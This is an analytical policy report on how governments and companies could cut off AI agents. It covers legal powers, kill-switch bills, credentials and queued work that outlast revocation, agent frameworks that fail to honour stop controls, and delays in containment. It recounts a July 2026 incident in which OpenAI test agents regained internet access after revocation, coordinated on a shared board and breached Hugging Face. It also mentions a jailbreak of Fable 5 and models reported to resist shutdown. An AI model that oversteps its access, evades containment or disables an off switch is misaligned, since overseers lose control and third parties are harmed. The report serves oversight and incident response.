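The main argument against using sanctions as a template is that they are built for people, companies and governments with legal identities. OFAC can spend months preparing a designation because the target will probably still have the same name when it is finished. An agent may have completed its task and disappeared before an official has written the entry. Even if the entry is ready in time, screening against a list of operators cannot stop an agent that is mistaken for its owner.

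A list of operators is therefore worth preparing, especially for banks and payment companies. A faster list of keys could supplement it. Services would download the entries automatically, and each entry would expire after a few days unless an official renewed it. Short expiry would limit the harm from mistakes and save services from checking keys that operators had long since replaced.

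## Who could order companies to cut agents off?

Most companies could cut agents off immediately under their existing customer contracts, but those contracts don't require them to. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, no law appears to let officials withdraw tools, logins and payments from AI agents as a class. Officials would have to adapt powers over exports, AI models, banks or national emergencies. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models within hours, which stopped people from chatting with those models as well as using them in agents.

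### What companies may do on their own

A suspension clause lets a supplier stop a service without ending the contract. The table summarises some standard terms as of 2025, though large customers often negotiate their own.

| Terms | When the company may suspend | Notice | Liability to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers | Breach, legal duty, or a risk of harm to anyone | No fixed period | At most $100 or a year's fees, whichever is higher |
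| Anthropic, businesses | Breach, legal bar, or a threat to the service | Reasonable efforts to give notice | None for losses from a suspension |
| AWS | Breach, fraud, or a security risk to AWS or others | Takes effect on notice | At most a year's fees |
| Google, programming interfaces | Any reason | None required | None |

Google's terms are the broadest, and would let it disconnect outside agents from Gmail's API even if the agents had done nothing wrong. The other companies mostly need a breach, a danger or a legal reason to do the same. A government order would supply the legal reason, so a company acting under one would have less risk of being sued by its customers than a company acting alone.

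Card networks' rules apply to banks and payment processors, not to cardholders. Nine days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Visa and Mastercard announced they were suspending operations in Russia. Cards from Russian banks kept working inside the country because a domestic system processed those payments.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Its other models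 stayed available.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated a way round Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, that could help make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had found only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find.

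Commerce relaxed the order in late June by letting a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press. It lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Steptoe, a law firm, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who sends a prompt never receives the model's weights or source code, and that under Commerce's own 2016 rule, potential access to technology does not "release" it. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.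 A lawsuit challenged the order on June 23, after Anthropic had been complying for 11 days.

A government can therefore withdraw a model in hours by sending one letter to one willing company. This is weak evidence that it could cut off agents, because the order covered whole models, so Fable 5 could not answer questions either. A company whose agent ran on Fable 5 could switch to another model, and the agent's email tokens and payment cards would still have worked. The order also affected Americans, whom it did not name, because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreigners. A company told to cut off "agents" might likewise disable far more than the government intended if it couldn't tell agents from chatbots.

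The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticises the Commerce Department for suspending the whole model instead of naming a prohibited use. A narrower order might have blocked only tool calls, but export law would be an awkward basis for it. Rozenshtein discusses a theory that some of a model's outputs are themselves controlled technology. That theory might cover code for a cyberattack but would hardly cover a hotel booking.

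The episode also affected other developers. An executive order of June 2 had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, and Just Security noted that the order cited no law that could support licensing. Yet on June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and about 12 days later the administration reportedly approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of another export order makes the government's framework voluntary in name only.

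The framework was still secret in October. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. The publicly known parts concern the release of new models, so they do little to help banks and email providers prepare to cut off agents already in use.

### Other powers that already exist

The last two columns of this table are judgements about how each power would work, since no government has used any of them against AI agents as a class.

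| Power | Whom it binds | Likely speed | Could it spare conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency economic powers | Americans dealing with foreign interests | A day, once the president declares an emergency | Yes, if it covers payments |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Weeks or months | Possibly, through limits on tools |
| UK emergency regulations | Potentially anyone in the UK | Hours or days | Yes, if ministers write them that way |
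| Chinese internet and AI rules | Network operators and AI services | Hours or days | Yes, but the written powers cover whole services or networks |
| Financial supervision | Banks and payment firms | The same day | Yes |
| Court injunction | The parties and those helping them | Days to months | Yes, if the judge writes it that way |

The Treasury used the main US emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, against Tornado Cash. Harvard Law Review notes that the law exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. That could give the government a better case for blocking an agent's actions, such as payments, than for blocking its text. The law requires a foreign interest, so it would be of little use against an American's agent buying from an American shop.

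Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Disabling tool calls could count as reducing a risk, but the Commission must first evaluate the model and find serious grounds for concern. It can't use these powers against the airline or bank that an agent deals with.

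The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make emergency regulations prohibiting specified activities if existing laws are not enough. The regulations lapse within about a week unless Parliament approves them. Ministers did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so they might hesitate to use it against software.

China's rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service whose provider commits a serious violation or refuses to correct one. Its Cybersecurity Law also allows restrictions on network communications in a particular region during a major security incident, with the State Council's approval. These restrictions would cut off people as well as agents.

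Financial supervisors can act quickly, though only on payments. On June 26, 2020, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority ordered the British arm of Wirecard, a collapsing German payments company, to stop all regulated activity. Customers of several finance apps that relied on Wirecard's British arm, including Pockit, lost access to their money until the authority lifted the restriction four days later. A supervisor could issue a narrower order requiring firms to decline only agents' payment tokens.

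Courts can also act fast when someone brings them a well-prepared case. In February 2010 Microsoft asked a federal judge in Virginia to break up Waledac, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. The judge ordered the company that runs the .com registry to cut off 277 domains before the network's unnamed operators knew about the case. A similar order could work against agents that depend on a few known addresses, but for millions of agents using ordinary websites there would be no short list of addresses to block.

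California's case against OpenAI has moved much more slowly. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, the state announced its investigation in September, and it sued on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants binding orders to end the alleged unlawful practices and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns how OpenAI tests experimental models, so customers' agents would probably keep running even if the state wins.

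### Bills that would require an off switch

The closest US proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House in July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order these steps after a serious incident, and a company that disobeyed could owe up to $20 million a day.

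The bill does not require a separate switch for agent features. It lists "disabling or restricting a capability" only among the options the department must consider when writing the rules. Still, an order to suspend a "use pattern" might cover tool calls, and the department would have to keep its orders proportionate to the incident.

The department could not act on a warning alone, because it would first have to determine that an incident had occurred. Incidents include an AI system interfering with its own shutdown, and unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing don't count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began inside a test of an unreleased model.

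The bill covers a company only if the system cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. The developer of the Lisbon agent's model might qualify, but the agent's maker almost certainly would not. Another problem, according to Semafor, is that capable models have tried to copy themselves, hide their motives or disable an off switch. A bank can decline a payment without the model's cooperation, so refusals by other companies would be a useful backup.

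A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would allow earlier action. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight that could cause $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The power would also cover a developer's internal use of a model, so it could apply to experiments like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. Because the Secretary could "restrict" a model as well as suspend it, an order might block only its tool use.

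The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That could prevent a repeat of June's improvised use of export law, but officials could not use other powers if the procedure proved too slow. Neither bill had become law by late November, when Lieu still hoped to pass his before the current Congress ended.

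State and European laws go less far. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models, and the law that followed in 2025 concentrates on transparency. The EU AI Act calls for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a "stop" button or similar procedure for the person overseeing them. An ordinary AI agent that books travel would probably not count as high-risk.

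### Would ending an agent's legal authority stop it?

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a "legal kill switch" that depends on contracts rather than an official's order. Each agent would appear in an independent registry, linked to a person or company legally responsible for it. A machine-readable contract would set out what the agent may do, and software would check it before the agent acts. Revocation would end the agent's authority.

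If the employee's company revokes the Lisbon agent's authority at noon and the agent tries to book a hotel at 12:05, the attempt will succeed unless the agent's harness or the hotel's server checks the contract and refuses the booking. The paper lists participants outside the framework as one of its limitations, and today those would include nearly every hotel.

The legal effect of a revocation may be incomplete. When a company dismisses a human buyer, a supplier who hasn't heard about it can often still hold the company to the buyer's next order, because the buyer still appears to have authority. Courts might apply the same reasoning to an AI agent. A public registry of revocations would help, because once a revocation was listed, a supplier could no longer reasonably say that it had no way of knowing.

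The proposal would therefore be most useful for deciding who pays after a cut-off and for giving companies a contractual reason to refuse an agent. It also argues that directors could not responsibly deploy an agent without a way to revoke its authority. That could lead companies to install the necessary checks before any government requires them.

### Duties to keep access open

Other laws discourage companies from refusing agents. European and British open banking rules let a bank shut out a customer's chosen licensed service only for justified reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access, and the bank must report the refusal to its regulator. Suspecting that the service might be an AI agent would probably not be enough. An unlicensed agent that uses its owner's password gets much less protection.

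Competition law makes it risky for companies to act together. If six banks agreed to refuse all outside agents on the same day, the agents' makers could accuse them of an illegal boycott. Under the US Defense Production Act, companies that follow a government-supervised voluntary agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims. The US disaster agency used the Act in August 2020 to coordinate supplies of masks and other medical goods. Officials would need to arrange such an agreement before an emergency.

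TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that shutdown orders also worry businesses that have built their operations on these models. Lieu and Moran's bill would require the department to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure and consider moving dependent systems to a backup or an earlier model. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source says foreign buyers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could disable it.

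The two bills treat appeals differently. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail, though the company could still go to court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing. Both procedures are for the AI company, so a hospital whose agents stopped working would have to rely on its supplier to appeal. The supplier might choose not to, in order to stay on good terms with the government.

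## What keeps acting after access has been revoked?

Bookings, payments and messages can still go through for hours or weeks after someone revokes an agent's access. Residual authority is any way the agent's earlier permission can still cause such an effect. It includes credentials that still work, as well as jobs, messages and payments the agent passed to other companies before the revocation. Each of those companies may have to act separately to end it, and some offer no way to check whether anything is still pending.

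### Credentials that still work

Google's access tokens for users last exactly an hour, and a revoked one typically stops working within a few seconds, according to *Google Cloud All access tokens aren't created equal* (2023). Microsoft's tokens last up to 28 hours in applications that can respond to revocation notices, so a revoked token could keep working much longer there if the notice were lost. The UK's Ministry of Justice limits its tokens to one hour because it could not revoke a longer-lived one before it expired, according to its *Token Lifetime Policy*.

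Refresh tokens last 90 days by default for most Microsoft applications. Each use produces a new refresh token, but Microsoft doesn't revoke the old one, so a forgotten copy may still work. According to *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019), an application can also keep using its Google refresh token after the user signs out of the browser, unless the user revokes the application's access or six months pass without use.

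A deleted API key can keep working for several minutes. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, deleted ten Google keys and kept sending requests with them. The keys worked for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of around 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, because some of Google's servers received the deletion later than others. The delay is avoidable, since Google's service account keys stopped working in about five seconds. Google first declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug.

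Much shorter delays can matter too. Leon cites a researcher who found that deleted AWS keys worked for another four seconds, long enough to create new credentials. Deleting the original key again would not revoke those new credentials.

An agent may also have passed credentials to sub-agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which someone terminates a supervising agent but the sub-agents it launched keep running unseen. The paper recommends passing the stop signal down to them. If a sub-agent has its own credential, that credential lasts until it expires, and only the organisation that issued it can cancel it sooner.

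The longest-lasting credentials are often ones that their owners have forgotten. GitGuardian, a company that scans code for leaked credentials, retests its old finds every year. According to *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), 64% of the working credentials the company had found in 2022 still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. This shows that few owners acted during that year. GitGuardian says owners leave leaked credentials in place because replacing them could break running software. It also found 24,008 different credentials in public MCP configuration files.

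GitGuardian sells products that address this problem, but academic researchers have found something similar. For *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) scanned about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including AWS, Stripe and OpenAI. The keys had been public for 12 months on average. The researchers emailed the owners and then tested the keys daily. Within two weeks, owners had revoked only about 26% of the 1,175 keys tested, and 660 still worked after 172 days. Many owners deleted the key from their web page without revoking it, so anybody who had copied it could still use it.

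Leaked keys aren't a representative sample of the keys agents hold. Companies would probably respond faster to a government order than to an email from strangers, but they still couldn't revoke keys they had forgotten.

### Work already handed over

Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that revoking a credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted. The company that received the request has to stop it. Many companies store requests in a queue that their software works through in order, and the software may not check again whether the sender still has permission.

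A webhook is a web address that a service contacts when something happens, such as an airline changing a flight time. Like the scheduled fare check, a webhook can start a new run of the agent even after the current run has been stopped.

Payments can continue after an agent loses access because the seller collects the money. A hotel may place a hold on a card, which sets the money aside, and collect it days later. Freezing the card usually prevents new approvals but doesn't cancel a hold the issuer has already approved. If the agent took out a subscription, the seller keeps charging for it. With a direct debit, the seller collects from the customer's bank account, so freezing the card doesn't stop the payments.

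The table gives typical arrangements, which vary between companies.

| What remains | Who can end it | When it ends unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | The issuer, or a service that stops accepting it | Usually after about an hour |
| Refresh token | The issuer | After months, or never if the agent keeps renewing it |
| API key | Its owner or the service that issued it | Often never |
| Sub-agent's credential | The organisation that issued it | At its own expiry date |
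| Scheduled job | Whoever runs the scheduler | Never, unless it has an end date |
| Queued message | The company that runs the queue or processes its messages | When software processes it or the queue's time limit passes (four days by default in Amazon's queue service) |
| Webhook | The service that sends the notices or the company that receives them | Often never |
| Reservation | The hotel or airline, or the customer by cancelling | At the deadline for payment or arrival |
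| Card hold | The merchant, sometimes with the issuer's help | When the merchant collects, or after a few days to about a month |
| Subscription | The customer, the seller or the card issuer | At the end of a fixed term, otherwise never |
| Direct debit | The customer or her bank | In the euro area, after 36 months without a collection |
| AP2 mandate | A credential provider or merchant that refuses it | At its expiry time |

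For some of these, the customer has a remedy afterwards. Under the main European direct debit scheme, for example, she can reclaim a payment within eight weeks without giving a reason.

A request that gets no reply is harder to deal with. If an agent tries to buy a ticket and loses access before the airline answers, the airline may or may not have sold the ticket. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request and asking the airline before anyone tries again. Many services can detect an exact repeat of a request, but an agent that gets no reply may change the details or use another tool, so the service may treat the second attempt as a new purchase.

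### The Lisbon trip after a cut at noon

Suppose that at noon on a Tuesday, the Lisbon agent's maker stops the agent's process and the employee's email provider cancels its refresh token. Both report success, and nobody does anything else. The times and prices here are invented, but each arrangement is an ordinary one. Just before noon:

- The agent has an access token for her email, issued at 11:40 and valid for 60 minutes. The email service checks only its signature and expiry time. A sub-agent at another company has a copy, which it is using to arrange an airport transfer.
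- A €310 flight booking is in a travel agency's queue, with a payment token attached.
- A hotel has placed a €280 hold on the company card. It will collect the money on Thursday at 18:00, when free cancellation ends.
- An AP2 mandate lets the agent spend up to €250 on a cheaper flight during the next 30 days.
- The maker's server checks fares at six every morning. It also receives notices of flight changes from the travel agency.

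| Time | What happens | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 12:06 | The travel agency's software reaches the queued booking and buys the €310 flight | The travel agency, or the company that issued the payment token |
| 12:15 | The sub-agent emails a taxi firm in the employee's name to confirm a pickup | The email provider, or the company that runs the sub-agent |
| 12:40 | The access token expires, and the email service refuses the sub-agent's next message | |
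| 15:10 | The airline moves the flight. The agency's notice starts a new run of the agent, which accepts the new time | The maker, by switching off the webhook |
| Wednesday 06:00 | The fare check starts another run. It finds a €240 flight and buys it under the mandate | The maker, by deleting the scheduled job, or the credential provider |
| Thursday 18:00 | The hotel collects €280 | The employee or the hotel, by cancelling the room |
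| 30 days after the cut | The mandate expires | |

Five effects happen after access is revoked, including €830 in charges. Blocking the agent's payment tokens at noon would have prevented €550 of that, but not the hotel's €280 charge. The employee can cancel the room herself if somebody tells her about it before Thursday evening.

The partial cut also causes a new mistake. On Wednesday the agent buys the cheaper flight but can't cancel the first one, because the travel agency sends its cancellation link by email and the agent has lost access to the mailbox. The employee now has two tickets, which the maker could have prevented by deleting the scheduled job.

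### Agent software that fails to stop

Stopping the agent at its maker may be less reliable than it looks. Developers often build harnesses with a framework, a ready-made package that includes controls for pausing, cancelling and timing out a run. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks: LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. None fully honoured all the stop controls tested.

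Khan first used small fixed programs with no AI model, so no model was resisting a stop. The tests found these software faults:

- **Pause.** Five frameworks let a developer require a person's approval before an action. All five paused the part of the run that was waiting for approval but carried out another action from the same step. If the person then said no, that action had already happened. CrewAI asked for a person's view only after the tool had run.
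- **Cancel.** All five Python frameworks could report a run as cancelled while a tool in a separate thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the rest) was still working. The tool then completed its action. LangGraph's JavaScript version had a similar fault.
- **Timeout.** In both LangGraph versions and Microsoft's framework, an action could happen after the program had reported that time was up. OpenAI's framework refused to set a timeout on a tool that it couldn't interrupt, which is a safer design.
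- **Resume.** After an approval, both versions of LangGraph could repeat an action that they had already completed.

Some of these behaviours may be deliberate design choices, and Khan leaves that question to the frameworks' developers. An operator who clicks "cancel" in an emergency has the same problem either way. Khan also found 13 similar failures that users had reported in public issue trackers, including a LlamaIndex task that ran to completion after its user cancelled it.

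Khan then ran LangGraph with live models. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action happened while the run was supposedly waiting for a person's approval. Each model had 300 runs:

| Model | Runs in which an action happened during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek chat | 0 |

The differences came from how often each model asked for several actions at once. Whenever a model did this in the pattern Khan was testing, the action went ahead.

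The overall rate of 18% doesn't describe everyday use, because Khan chose three tasks that tended to produce this pattern. In a separate customer service benchmark, models usually made changes one at a time. But when Khan gave GPT-4o five tasks that each needed two independent actions, such as releasing software and telling the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Newer models may behave differently. The live runs tested only approval pauses, so they don't show how often a cancelled agent keeps acting.

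Khan fixed the measured failures with SoundGate, a separate program that must release each action before a tool can perform it. It holds an action until a person decides, and blocks rejected actions, repeated actions and all actions from a cancelled run. With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs performed an action during the pause. SoundGate added about a millisecond to each change the agent made.

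This works only if every tool that can affect the outside world goes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, it can still act after a cancellation. Khan therefore also used the operating system to block the agent's tools from reaching any network address except the gate's. A forgotten tool that tries to send an email, for example, then produces an error. Tools that act through shared files or other programs on the same machine need further restrictions.

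A gate like this could have blocked the sub-agent's email to the taxi firm if the sub-agent's tool calls had also gone through it. It couldn't have stopped the €310 flight, because the request had left the agent's software before noon.

### Proving that an agent has stopped

At noon, the Lisbon agent's maker could have shown an official a receipt for the cancellation, a record that the process had ended, and the email provider's confirmation that it had cancelled the refresh token. All three would have been genuine, but the agent's earlier permission would still have caused five effects.

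*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why a cancellation receipt, an ended process or a revoked token isn't enough to show that all of an agent's work has stopped. A cancellation receipt shows that a service accepted the request to stop. Under MCP and A2A, a protocol through which agents give each other tasks, cancellation relies on the service's cooperation, so the receipt doesn't guarantee that the work has ended. The end of a process shows only that one program on one machine has stopped, and a revoked token shows only that one credential no longer works. None of this evidence shows what happened to a message that another company accepted earlier.

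Their paper proposes a procedure that would account for such messages:

1. **The cut.** A central record retires the original permission. From then on, nobody can use it to create or extend an agent's authority, but work that is already under way can continue.
2. **The fences.** Each provider, such as the travel agency or the email service, sets up a fence in its own system. After that point, it refuses any action that relies on the retired permission. It issues a receipt for each outstanding action that it accepted before the fence.
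3. **The messages in transit.** The cut freezes a list of every message that one provider has sent to another under the old permission. Each message must end in exactly one way: the recipient accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired.

The message list is necessary because two providers can each report truthfully that they have no work waiting while a message is travelling between them. If *T* is the frozen list, the check requires

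messages sent = *T* = messages with a final outcome

The procedure compares each message's identity, not just the totals. Otherwise, a missing message and a duplicate could cancel each other out.

The cut at noon would not by itself stop the Lisbon flight booking. Whether the booking goes through depends on when the travel agency sets up its fence. If the fence goes up at 12:04, the agency's software rejects the booking at 12:06. If it goes up at 12:10, the agency has already bought the ticket, and the procedure can only record the purchase.

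Like VERA, the rule for withdrawing links in a delegation chain, the procedure does not cut off an agent that still has a valid permission from somebody else. It also lets the agent continue a job it started under the retired permission, but only after the system has authorised the job again under the remaining one. If the job needed both permissions, the agent must stop.

The result is one of three verdicts:

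| Verdict | Meaning | Lisbon example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every fence is in place, and the evidence accounts for all earlier work and messages | Every provider has given complete evidence |
| Not quiescent | Somebody has found work that can still act | The flight booking is still in the queue, with no fence |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory | The hotel's system doesn't answer |

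Known remaining work makes the verdict "not quiescent" even if other evidence is missing. Waiting doesn't turn either of the negative verdicts into "quiescent".

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure in 17 cases on a simulated system. In each of the main comparisons, a worker program had already scheduled an action when the stop arrived. The action still went through in both cases that used only a cancellation and in the one that used a cut without a fence. The system refused the action in both cases that used a cut and a fence. It also refused the action after a restart and when a second program was working from records it had opened before the cut. In two cases with missing evidence, the verdict was correctly "indeterminate".

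All 17 cases gave the expected result. A separately written checker agreed with those results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified. This is good evidence that the fence is responsible for the difference, but the test used no real email service, bank or airline. Companies would still have to build fences into their own systems.

"Quiescent" also has a narrow meaning. Actions accepted earlier still stand, so the hotel could still collect its €280 if it had accepted the booking before its fence. The term also covers only the providers on a list drawn up beforehand, so an agent that had used an unlisted service could still act through that service.

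The biggest limit is that some providers offer no way to check. If the hotel can't report pending work, set up a fence, guarantee an expiry time or confirm a final outcome, an outsider can't tell a finished request from one that will take effect later. Zhu and Wang show that no procedure can reliably settle the question from the remaining evidence. Many ordinary websites are probably like this, since they handle an agent's booking like any other customer's. An official who got an "indeterminate" verdict would have to keep other restrictions in place, such as a block on the agent's payment tokens, at least until the last known mandate expired.

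## How quickly could access be cut across many companies?

One company can cut off agents within minutes or hours of deciding to, but a cut-off across many companies would probably take days. Much of the delay comes from noticing the problem, working out whose agents are responsible and deciding what to do, all before anyone revokes a credential. In July 2026, OpenAI took more than 11 days to notice that its test agents had regained access to the internet, and then five and a half hours to begin stopping them. No published exercise appears to have rehearsed a cut-off of agents across several companies.

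### Five parts of the delay

The delay in cutting off an agent starts with its first harmful action. Somebody must notice the action (detection), then find out whose agent it is and which accounts, keys or model it uses (attribution). A person with the authority to order a cut-off must then do so (decision), and every machine that has to enforce the order must start enforcing it (propagation). Any residual authority, such as a token that still works or a queued booking, adds a final delay.

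These parts can overlap. OpenAI began stopping its agents in July before it knew what they had done to Hugging Face. The measured time ends when the agents can no longer act, even if copies of them still exist. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly distinguishes containment, which an AI system may survive, from the later work of neutralising the threat.

### Why the slowest necessary company sets the total

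Suppose officials order six companies at noon to cut off a group of agents, and each company controls a different service that the agents use. Five companies finish after 10, 15, 20, 30 and 45 minutes. The sixth takes nine hours. The average is 1 hour 50 minutes, but the agents can keep acting through the sixth company's service until 9 p.m.

A slow company matters only if nobody else can close the same route. The cloud provider, the airline and the card issuer can each stop the Lisbon agent's flight purchase, so the fastest of the three closes that route. The agent has lost all its routes only when the slowest route has closed:

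*T* = the longest, over all routes, of the shortest time in which any company can block that route

Here is an invented example for an agent that can buy tickets and send email:

| Route | Companies that could block it | Route closes after |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a ticket | Card issuer (20 minutes), airline (3 hours), cloud provider (8 hours) | 20 minutes |
| Sending email | Email provider (5 hours), cloud provider (8 hours) | 5 hours |

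The total is five hours. An email provider that acted within an hour would cut it by four hours, but a faster card issuer would not change it. Officials preparing for an emergency should therefore look for slow routes that have no quicker alternative.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

The best record of such delays comes from an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, in which agents compromised some of OpenAI's own systems and then parts of Hugging Face. Most of the times below come from OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* (2026). The time of the last action at Hugging Face comes from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's own report by the IT company noze.

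| Date and time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about the agents. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4, late | The agents' activity causes an outage in an internal service |
| July 5 | Responders find the compromise, take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
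| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first confirmed internal data from Hugging Face |
| July 13, 14:14 | The last recorded action at Hugging Face takes place, after its staff have cut network access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
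| July 19, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises a new alert |
| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to replace credentials it has found, and learns that Hugging Face has already replaced two of them |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down another saved version from the same model family |

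In the first round of revocations, deciding to cut access took longest. OpenAI did not revoke the agents' credentials until July 5, eight days after an alert arrived on June 27. An internal team had already seen agents with forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders who handled the July 5 response did not understand how significant the agents' unauthorised communication was.

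The agents regained internet access a little over two days after the credentials were revoked on July 5, through a weakness that OpenAI had not yet found. The company had closed the route it knew about and restarted the tests.

Detection was the slow part of the second round. Once the alert came, OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs. The alert arrived at 5:03 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, which may explain some of the delay. Meanwhile, agents read 956 stored secrets and created a new administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later.

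Agents can take many actions in a few hours. According to noze, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the attack, including 7,677 on July 11. At that day's rate, a delay as long as OpenAI's on July 19 would allow about 1,800 more actions.

Attribution depended partly on luck. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had revoked the affected credentials but did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day without suspecting its own agents. The companies connected their investigations only on July 20, when they found that both involved the same stolen credentials. Hugging Face also recognised one of OpenAI's server names and an outside account that the agents had used.

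The law did not require OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. Laws in California and New York require disclosure only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). If OpenAI had found the credentials and replaced its own keys without telling anyone, Hugging Face might have taken much longer to learn who had attacked it.

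Revocation also had to cover more agents as time passed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that one agent started a new shared message board on the evening of July 8. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and roughly 1,200 had used it by the end of July 13. About 700 took part in the attack.

The revocation dates come from OpenAI's own account because the investigation did not cover the company's response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the first revocation to July 4, based on a talk by the company. The later technical report dates it to July 5, the day after the outage began.

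OpenAI has since set faster targets. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The company is also building a system to end tests automatically when nobody answers. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These targets apply to OpenAI's own research and don't cover how quickly it would cut off customers' agents.

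### How fast each lever has worked

In the table below, "measured" means a log, a test or published dates support the figure. "Claimed" means the figure comes from a company's or reporter's statement without a detailed record, and "estimated" means it is inferred from how the system works.

| Lever | What the time covers | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI on July 19, from alert to first stopped runs | 5 hours 34 minutes | Measured |
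| Developer | Anthropic's June 2026 withdrawal of two models, from government letter to withdrawal | Within hours | Claimed |
| Identity system | Deleted Google API keys, from deletion until they stopped working | About 8 to 23 minutes | Measured |
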